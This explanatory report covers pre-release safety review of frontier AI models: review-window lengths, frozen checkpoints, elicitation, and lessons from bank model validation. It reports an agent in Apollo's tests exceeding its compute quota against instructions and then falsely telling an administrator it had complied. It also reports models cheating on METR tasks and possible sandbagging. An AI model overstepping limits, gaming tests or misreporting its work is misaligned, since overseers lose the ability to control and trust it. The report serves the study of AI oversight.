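# Minimum review periods and frozen checkpoints in AI safety review

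## How a frontier model is reviewed before release

Before an AI company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, its safety staff and a few outside organisations test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. The company decides how long these reviewers get and which version they test, which may not be the version the public ends up using. A developer could guarantee its reviewers a minimum review period, which gives them at least a set amount of time, or a frozen checkpoint, which means they test the exact model that will be released. The effect of either guarantee depends on how a model gets from training to release, because the model keeps changing during that process.

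### From training to launch

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and declines some requests. At various points in training, the developer saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "snapshot" for the same thing.

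Checkpoints of the same model can behave quite differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives an example in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's tests and risks. Outside testers worked on GPT‑4o in four phases: ten people on early checkpoints, 30 on checkpoints with some safety measures in place, 65 on later checkpoints and candidates for release, and 65 on the final candidates, using the iPhone app as a customer would. On a test of whether the model refused to identify a speaker by voice when it should have, the score rose from 0.83 for an early version to 0.98 for the deployed version. Accuracy on questions about sensitive traits, such as a speaker's accent, rose from 0.60 to 0.84. OpenAI used the testers' findings to build its fixes, but a report on the early version would have been wrong about the released one.

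A developer normally goes through a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before deciding on release, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Late in that cycle the developer settles on a release candidate, the version it intends to ship unless review finds a reason not to. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgment of risk on what the release candidate can do and on the trend leading up to it.

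Developers release a model with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, while a filter is separate software that the developer can change without altering the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. The general public gets Fable, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and vetted users get Mythos, with some of those blocks relaxed. A guarantee should list the safeguards by name, because descriptions of them can be inconsistent even within one document. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none.

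The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, can also affect what a reviewer sees. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in the prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site, made the model handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. A reviewer who tests through the programming interface may therefore see worse behaviour than a user of the website.

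A launch can also happen in stages. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. So safeguards may still be changing shortly before launch, and "release" could mean the day the first customer gets access or the day everyone does.

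### Who reviews, and on what terms

Most of the testing happens inside the company, as Anthropic states in both of its 2026 system cards. An internal reviewer is an employee who tests or judges the model's safety and did not build it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and decides whether a model has reached one of the company's danger thresholds. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, which covers two reasoning models launched in April 2025, records the group's conclusion that neither model reached the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Internal reviewers usually have the easiest access to a model, but they work for the same company as the people who want to release it.

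Contracted reviewers are outside people or organisations that get access by agreement to test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides their work into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion, for example about the model's skill at hacking. In expert probing, specialists such as biologists try out their own scenarios and score how much the model helped. In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders examine how it ran them. OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the worst-case test meant retraining the model to be as dangerous as possible, and few outside groups have the equipment for that. The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

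OpenAI's contracted reviewers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers them payment, which never depends on the result. By default, they get models that are ready or intended for public release, and OpenAI gives deeper access when it agrees that a test needs it.

Government institutes also test models before release. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that let the US institute test new models before and after release. For o3 and o4-mini, the US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute tested those areas, chemistry, and autonomy, as well as what OpenAI called an early version of the safeguards. This access rested on voluntary agreements, so a guarantee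 written for contracted reviewers would also cover the institutes unless its drafters exclude them.

Outside review has recently begun to extend beyond the weeks before a launch. In September, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported OpenAI's plan for such testing, though the company had not yet named partners or terms. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised outside evaluators employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme fell short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*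 (2026), saying that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, has designed a review to repeat at intervals, regardless of what companies are releasing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they use and monitor them. This approach is useful for dangers that arise inside a company before any launch, but it gives no assurance about a particular model on the day it ships. Minimum review periods and frozen checkpoints are meant to provide that assurance.

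### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Pattern Labs, a security firm, gave o3 a set of hacking challenges, and the model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Developers use results like these to judge how strong their safeguards need to be.

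Reviewers test whether safeguards hold when somebody tries to get around them. For Astra, OpenAI describes internal and external attempts to jailbreak the model (trick it into answering what it should refuse), repeat tests with jailbreaks that had worked in earlier periods, and rounds of automated attack. Such tests provide little evidence about the released model unless they use the safeguards that will ship with it.

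A third group of tests measures the model's tendencies, meaning what it does when no one asks it for harm. Apollo Research specialises in these tests, and its page *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly working toward a goal against the wishes of users or developers). The comparisons in that assessment included pre-release checkpoints. In Apollo's earlier tests of o3 and o4-mini, researchers gave an agent 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500 and told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. Post-training shapes such tendencies, so a finding about them can go out of date with the next checkpoint.

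"Red-teaming" can fall into more than one of these groups, and the companies use the word differently. OpenAI uses it only for stress tests of particular safeguards and keeps expert probing separate. Anthropic's "expert red teaming" includes exercises in which biology and chemistry specialists try to plan a catastrophic scenario with help from a model whose refusals have been removed, then rate that help from 0 to 4. A contract that gives reviewers "time for red-teaming" without specifying which kind could guarantee them very little.

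None of these tests predicts behaviour in the world very well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to generalise from the results to settings that weren't tested. With more time and the right model, reviewers could try more settings, which would reduce the problem somewhat but not remove it.

### Elicitation

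A capability test can fail to find a dangerous skill because the model lacks it or because the testers did not bring it out. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to try to get a model's best performance, so that the test does not understate what it can do. Completing an attack proves that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed in another attempt or with different tools.

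Refusals are the most obvious obstacle to measuring what a model can do. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on long questions about making biological weapons, the launch candidates consistently refused every question about operational planning. Developers also train "helpful-only" versions to answer any request, so that they can measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every category. Someone with access only to the launch candidates could have mistaken refusal for inability. On a separate test about faults in laboratory protocols, the helpful-only o3 with a web browser was the only version tested that beat the median expert score of 42%. OpenAI tried several ways to elicit the models' capabilities but still described its results as a "lower bound" on what the models could do.

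Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos 5.1. Refusals lowered scores in biology, so its experts mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which the company describes as representative of the final model. That may well be right, but it is Anthropic's own judgment. The company also notes that some weaknesses its experts saw, such as overoptimistic plans, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Reviewers may therefore need both the version that best shows what a model can do and the version that is released, since the two are never quite the same.

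Elicitation also takes time because rare successes take many attempts to find. Suppose a model can complete some attack once in 50 tries, each independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which comes to about 22% for 12 tries and 87% for 100. A reviewer who stops at 12 will most likely report that the model cannot do it. And this assumes that the tools and prompts are already good, when in practice reviewers have to read failed attempts, work out what went wrong, fix the setup and run everything again. A model may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that it would not necessarily show up there and that catching it will probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

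### The two guarantees

A minimum review period is the shortest time, promised in advance, allowed between handing a model to reviewers and releasing it. It needs a review clock, which is a rule for when the period starts, pauses, restarts and ends. A frozen checkpoint is a release candidate, including its settings and safeguards, that the developer either leaves unchanged from the start of review until release or submits for re-review if it changes. The re-review will usually be narrower than the original review.

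A minimum review period fails without a frozen checkpoint, and the reverse is also true. Suppose a developer promises a contracted reviewer 30 days and hands over a checkpoint on 1 March. The reviewer builds tools for it, studies its failures and reports that it cannot break into a simulated company network. On 20 March, the developer runs another round of post-training to make the model better at long computer tasks, and on 31 March it releases the resulting model. The reviewer got the promised 30 days, but the report describes the earlier checkpoint, which nobody will use, and the extra training targeted the skill that the reviewer had found lacking.

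Now suppose the developer promises the reviewer the exact release version but no minimum review time. It finishes the model on 30 March, hands it over that morning with its filters and system prompt, and releases it the next day. The reviewer has the right model but can do little more than run a set of automated tests. If the model fails the network exercise a few times, there aren't enough days left to find out whether the model or the setup was at fault.

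The first half of this case is plausible. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days, although OpenAI says it gave its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

A review ought to achieve what American bank regulators call "effective challenge". The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. Those experts need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. The guidance covers the statistical models that banks use and excludes generative AI, but the definition is easy to apply to frontier models.

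Reviewers need enough time and access to the right model before their expertise, independence and standing can be effective. An expert with one day can do little more than run existing automated tests. Independence guards against a slanted report, but an honest report on a superseded checkpoint still misinforms whoever decides on the launch. The power to hold up a release cannot help if the finding arrives after it. Time and access alone do not produce effective challenge, because a developer could give two months with the right model to reviewers who lack the skill to test it, or whose findings the developer can ignore.

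## What reviewers have been given so far

The public record of review times comes from system cards, evaluators' reports and a few newspaper stories with anonymous sources. It begins with GPT‑4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, which testers had for up to six months, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* relays their account. It roughly fits the GPT‑4 system card, where OpenAI wrote that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but didn't state how long they had access. The blogger miclchen quotes that passage in a list of published review times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen drafted the list with Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it.

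### One week for GPT‑4o

A year later OpenAI tested GPT‑4o for catastrophic risks in a single week. The Washington Post reported this in July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted the story. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. The team was also trying out a new procedure, because GPT‑4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks.

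A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the team started dry runs a few weeks before launch and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that everyone could start as soon as the model was ready. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested.

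This person thought a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", and said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it would allocate more time in future. Nobody disputes that the tests were given a week, only whether a week was enough. The fallback was a sensible precaution because it gave the leaders something to ship on the day even if the new version failed, but it would not have helped against a danger that takes more than a week to find.

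The week also covers only one part of the review. OpenAI reports in the GPT‑4o system card that outside red-teaming involved more than 100 people and ran from early March to late June 2024. GPT‑4o launched on 13 May, about ten weeks after that work began and six weeks before it ended. The testers focused on problems that speech might introduce, whereas most of the preparedness tests dealt with text and images.

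Testing after launch made sense because OpenAI had held back some features for further safety work. The voice function was by then due in the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Some reviewers therefore had one week with GPT‑4o, while others had nearly four months.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 that OpenAI, which used to allow months for safety testing, now allowed days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes the newspaper's eight sources as OpenAI staff or outside testers. They said they had "just days" to test recent models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), they also had fewer resources, and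 the tests had become less thorough. Some testers expected to have less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats a quotation from one current tester, who called the hurry reckless and thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

An anonymous source said that testers found some of GPT‑4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. If that's right, a review of a few weeks would have missed them. But this is one person's recollection, and the retellings don't specify which capabilities these were or whether anyone had been looking for them from the start. Testers may also find the same capabilities much faster now because they know to look for them.

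The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking whether models could be adapted for misuse, such as making biological weapons. This involves fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that a fine-tuned GPT‑4o could solve a particular biological task but gave no such result for newer models. A short review makes this kind of omission more likely, since fine-tuning takes longer to set up than a list of questions.

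Another complaint was that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints and then kept developing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders can't check this without access to both, and nearly identical models could still differ in ways that matter to a reviewer. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, that the public o3 differed from the preview version ARC Prize had tested in December 2024, but that preview was four months old by then and the test had nothing to do with safety.

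OpenAI explained the shorter times by saying that it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also pointed out that there is no agreed requirement for fine-tuning tests, and said that it follows best practice and documents what it does. Automation is a reasonable answer for existing tests, because a computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but it doesn't help much with dangers that nobody has written a test for yet.

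### METR's time with OpenAI's models

The newspaper's phrase "just days" fairly describes the time given to at least one outside reviewer, METR, which has published enough dates to check. In 2024 METR got o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview on 3 September, and stopped testing both on 9 September, three days before they launched. That gave it 12 days for o1-mini and 6 for o1-preview. For GPT‑4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint a week before the release on 27 February 2025. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2025) called its own pre-release evaluations "extensive", which could mean a few days or several months.

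METR had longer with o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI says METR worked on the earlier checkpoints for 15 days, while METR's report and The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* both give three weeks. These figures may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks, but that is a guess. A guarantee of "15 days" should specify working or calendar days.

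Even so, Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR describing this as "a relatively short time". METR had tried o3 only with simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected higher scores with more elicitation. The Financial Times' "days" is too low for METR's work on o3, but it could still be right for other testers, or for the time anyone had with the final version.

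The o3 system card reports ratings from outside red-teamers, who compared the models' answers about images and picked the least safe. OpenAI supplied several near-final checkpoints during the work and grouped them together in the published ratings, so a reader can't tell whether the last checkpoint was better or worse than the earlier ones.

The review period got longer again with GPT‑5. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August, and published its report when the model came out on 7 August. miclchen considers these four weeks, about three of them spent on active work, the longest documented window among recent models. METR also got more information than before. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI monitor to read GPT‑5's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming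 on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

### Two weeks in November 2025

For GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR published a dated log of its access. It lets a reader see how much of a review period was usable:

- 4 November: METR gets an early checkpoint, and a day later a version with visible reasoning.
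- 7 November: it gets another checkpoint.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most critical questions on METR's checklist, sent five days earlier.
- 11 November: OpenAI tells METR that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

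METR accurately calls this a two-week evaluation. But all the results it gives for the final model date from after the warning on 12 November, which came two days before the preliminary report and a week before METR published on 19 November. Until 11 November, METR could not have known that it was testing the final model.

The early checkpoint was still useful. METR read many of the checkpoint's failed attempts and found seven faulty tasks in its own test suite, for example because they assumed tools the model didn't have. Leaving those tasks out raised the final model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR didn't think the change affected its conclusion about risk. But finding the faulty tasks this way suggests that a reviewer can use an early version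 to get its tests working, if it then has enough time to run them on the final one.

METR did not have time to do everything it wanted. It had no exact comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's, which it attributed to infrastructure. It read the model's reasoning in only 81 transcripts, drawn from two checkpoints.

### OpenAI's releases in 2026

The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT‑5.5 over eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, according to a passage of OpenAI's system card quoted by miclchen.

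METR (2026) had better access to GPT‑5.6 Sol, released that June, than to the models in its earlier reviews. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning. METR's post gives no dates, so the public knows which version METR tested but not for how long.

Testing the right version didn't produce a firm measurement either. GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR attributes the uncertainty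 to the cheating and doesn't mention the schedule, so this case isn't evidence that a longer review would have resolved it.

METR keeps a public list of its evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The latest entry is its 22 September 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The list has no entry for GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month. METR may still have had access to Astra, since it also discusses some of its work in the companies' system cards.

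### Anthropic's models

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's models have mostly had about a week. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in one week. The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

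Two months later, the UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. Reviewers need part of any window for setup and writing up, so a promised seven days may leave three for trying to break the model.

For Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the UK institute's time fell to three working days, while CAISI again had a week. Apollo, which had assessed earlier frontier models for deception and scheming, got a first checkpoint on 24 January and a second on 26 January. That left up to 12 days before launch, though Apollo has indicated that the real testing time was shorter. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount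 of time", and Anthropic released the model without one. This is the clearest case on record of a lack of time changing a review's outcome.

According to the Financial Times' unnamed sources, Anthropic refused to give the UK institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern in the institute and elsewhere in the British government. To cover this case, a guarantee of minimum review time would also have to specify who gets access.

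### Google, Meta and xAI

The only Google access period in miclchen's list is for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google wrote that outside groups had access to a February 2024 checkpoint "for a number of weeks", which could mean three weeks or ten. They had black-box access, so they could send the model questions and read its answers but couldn't look inside it.

The list has no entry for Meta, xAI or any later Gemini model. It includes only models for which miclchen found a specific or approximate duration, so Google, Meta and xAI may have arranged long reviews without publishing the dates, or may have published dates that miclchen missed. METR's list of evaluations has no Google, Meta or xAI model, although xAI has given METR access to its models.

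### The record as a table

| Model and release | Reviewer | Time given | Version seen | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4, March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside testers | Up to six months | Not stated | Financial Times' sources, via Windows Central |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside testers | "A number of weeks" | February 2024 checkpoint | Google, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT‑4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Newly finished model | Washington Post's sources, in the Sun Journal |
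| GPT‑4o, May 2024 | Over 100 outside red-teamers | Early March to late June | Successive snapshots, then final candidates | OpenAI |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 days and 6 days | Not stated | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week | Not stated | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT‑4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
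| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI; METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT‑5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks' work, starting four weeks before release | A first checkpoint; later ones not stated | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute; Apollo | Under a week each | Early snapshot (UK institute) | Charnock and colleagues; Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
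| GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early checkpoint, then the final one | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Not stated | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute; CAISI; Apollo | 3 working days; one week; under 12 days | Two checkpoints (Apollo) | Anthropic, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT‑5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
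| GPT‑5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK institute | None before release | None | Financial Times' sources, via Ticong |

### Which way the windows have moved

Review times are much shorter than the six months reported for GPT‑4, and since 2024 they have changed in different directions for different reviewers. Comparisons are fairest when they follow one reviewer with one developer. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from under two weeks in 2024 to three weeks for GPT‑5, fell to two weeks for GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, and then went unreported. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then three working days, and then nothing for Mythos 5.1. Over the same period, METR got better versions to review, from an earlier checkpoint of GPT‑4.5 to the final checkpoint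 of GPT‑5.6 Sol.

Surveys of the field give a similar picture. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders have only rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch, and Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators continue to get "days rather than weeks". Charnock and colleagues' evidence is not fully independent of the table, because they based their survey of company practice on reports published by developers and evaluators, including some of those in the table.

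Other evidence mostly supports what the anonymous newspaper sources said about the length of reviews. OpenAI's representative confirmed the one-week figure for GPT‑4o, the date when OpenAI began recruiting experts for GPT‑4 is consistent with six months of testing, and METR's dates for o1-preview and GPT‑4.5 match "just days". The sources' claims about quality, such as less thorough testing, have no comparable support. People who talk to reporters about rushed safety work are also likely to be those who were unhappy with it.

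Evaluators' own reports are better evidence, but they aren't fully independent of the developers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT‑5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions as a result. It acknowledges, though, that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access to the next model. It still complained about the short time it had to evaluate o3, which is some reason to trust its other accounts.

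OpenAI appears in more rows than any other developer, largely because METR has reported on so many of its models and both organisations published dates. The table doesn't show that OpenAI gives reviewers less time than companies that publish nothing. It also has little information about the employees who do most of the testing. The only testing period it lists for a named internal team is the preparedness team's week with GPT‑4o, which the public learned about from a newspaper.

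## Validation deadlines and backlogs in banks

Banks have checked their models independently for far longer than AI companies have. They use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, estimate how much a set of trades could lose and calculate how much capital they must hold. In banking, validation is the independent check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. American bank regulators' guidance doesn't set a number of days for validation that could be reused as a minimum review period for frontier models, but the banking record does show how validation goes wrong when time is short and how it can still go wrong when there is plenty of time.

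### Four clocks

A bank's validators may work under four timing rules. The first calls for validation before a model is first used. The second governs temporary use of a model whose validation is unfinished. The third sets how often validators re-examine a model already in use. The fourth applies when the bank needs its supervisor's permission and concerns how long the supervisor takes to decide.

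For 15 years, the US rule on banks' first use of a model was part of SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. According to Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022), a report by the central bank's internal watchdog, banks were supposed to validate every component of a model under SR 11-7. If they couldn't finish before they began using it, they were supposed to record that and tell users and senior managers.

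On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the revised guidance that defines effective challenge. They write that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use", but give no number of days. The timing can vary with the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, gaps in the data and "other practical constraints". An equivalent rule for AI would place review before first use without setting a minimum length, so a developer could comply by giving its reviewers one afternoon.

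SR 26-2 also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model temporarily before validation is complete. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies set no deadline for finishing validation, so the exception could last as long as the bank thinks the need does. An AI company that copied this rule would benefit from adding an expiry date.

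The agencies state that SR 26-2 isn't enforceable and that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes both generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including both of these kinds. Until the agencies go further, the guidance sets no validation timetable for a bank that adopts a frontier model.

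Numbers are easier to find for revalidation, because banks set their own intervals. In 2024, RMA, an association for bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. More than 90% said they formally reviewed their highest-risk models once a year. Validation, which is a deeper check, was less frequent. Half validated their highest-risk models every two years, a quarter did so every year, and the remaining quarter did so less often than every two years. Just over half validated moderate-risk models every three years and low-risk models every five.

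These intervals limit how long a model can go unchecked. They suit a credit model that stays in use for years, but OpenAI went from GPT‑5 to GPT‑6 Astra in 13 months, so a frontier model could be replaced before a two-year validation fell due. Another survey finding is more useful for AI companies: 68% of respondents said that a formal review had sometimes led to an immediate validation. A light check at regular intervals can be worthwhile if it can trigger a heavier one.

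Supervisory approval works differently because the bank does not make the decision. For example, a bank may need a supervisor's permission to use a model to calculate its required capital. The bank has to wait while the supervisor decides, so the supervisor can take as long as the work requires unless a deadline applies, and such a deadline would mainly protect the bank.

Banks can also avoid the wait by treating a model as exempt. JPMorgan did so in 2012 with a model discussed below, according to a letter Senator Carl Levin sent to bank regulators on behalf of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012). (The letter must be misdated, since it describes a hearing held in March 2013.) The bank had no plans to use the model for regulatory purposes, so it didn't submit the model to the OCC. The OCC didn't notice the change at the time, but later decided that the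 bank should have asked for approval.

None of these four timing rules guarantees validators a minimum amount of time. The revalidation cycle sets a maximum time between checks. Validation before first use and supervisory approval can both keep a model out of use until someone signs off, which may be enough if that person is free to refuse until the work is done. But a validator under pressure to sign can't cite a minimum number of days that the bank must allow for review.

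### Eight weeks for stress-test models

The Federal Reserve came closer to a fixed review period when it validated its own models. Every year it tests whether the largest American banks could survive a severe recession, using models that project each bank's profits and losses. It expects its staff to manage these models by the standards it sets for banks. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015) examines how well the staff met those standards.

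In the 2014–15 round, reviewers had eight weeks to do the initial validation of each model. They sorted their findings by severity, and the developers had to respond to every critical finding before the model went into use. Reviewers then had another three weeks to check those responses. This arrangement has much of what a drafter would want: a known period, separate time for checking fixes, and a rule that serious findings delay the launch.

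However, the reviewers had much less than eight weeks of working time. About 85 people from across the Federal Reserve System did the validation alongside their ordinary jobs, and one team got its data late because of the procedures for granting access. In March 2014, the Federal Reserve's validation unit compared itself with large banks and found that they generally employed full-time validators all year. It considered its own staffing, and the limited review time that resulted, to be its largest departure from industry practice.

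Changes made after the window closed matter even more for AI. Developers could still change a model if the group overseeing development agreed, and some changes were needed to fix problems that validation had found. But the reviewers had returned to other work, and several told the inspector general that they couldn't check late changes before the model was used. Some looked at them during the following year's round, and some hadn't known about them at all.

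The validation unit itself found a significantly higher risk of error in models that had changed substantially after the review period, and attributed this to a lack of time to test and validate the changes. The inspector general doesn't give the number of errors, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Still, this is evidence from practice that a minimum review period needs a frozen checkpoint.

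The Federal Reserve tightened its controls by requiring developers to describe each late change in detail and get managers' approval. Validators received the log of changes only after the models were in use, which was too late to object. The Federal Reserve also adopted a two-year development cycle that, with some exceptions, kept new models out of use in the year they were first proposed. A permanent team of validators, led from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, was to take over by the end of 2016. The inspector general thought full-time staff would help but warned that they might still have too little time to review a change made just before a model was used. Management agreed to develop a way to identify important changes and to have validators check them.

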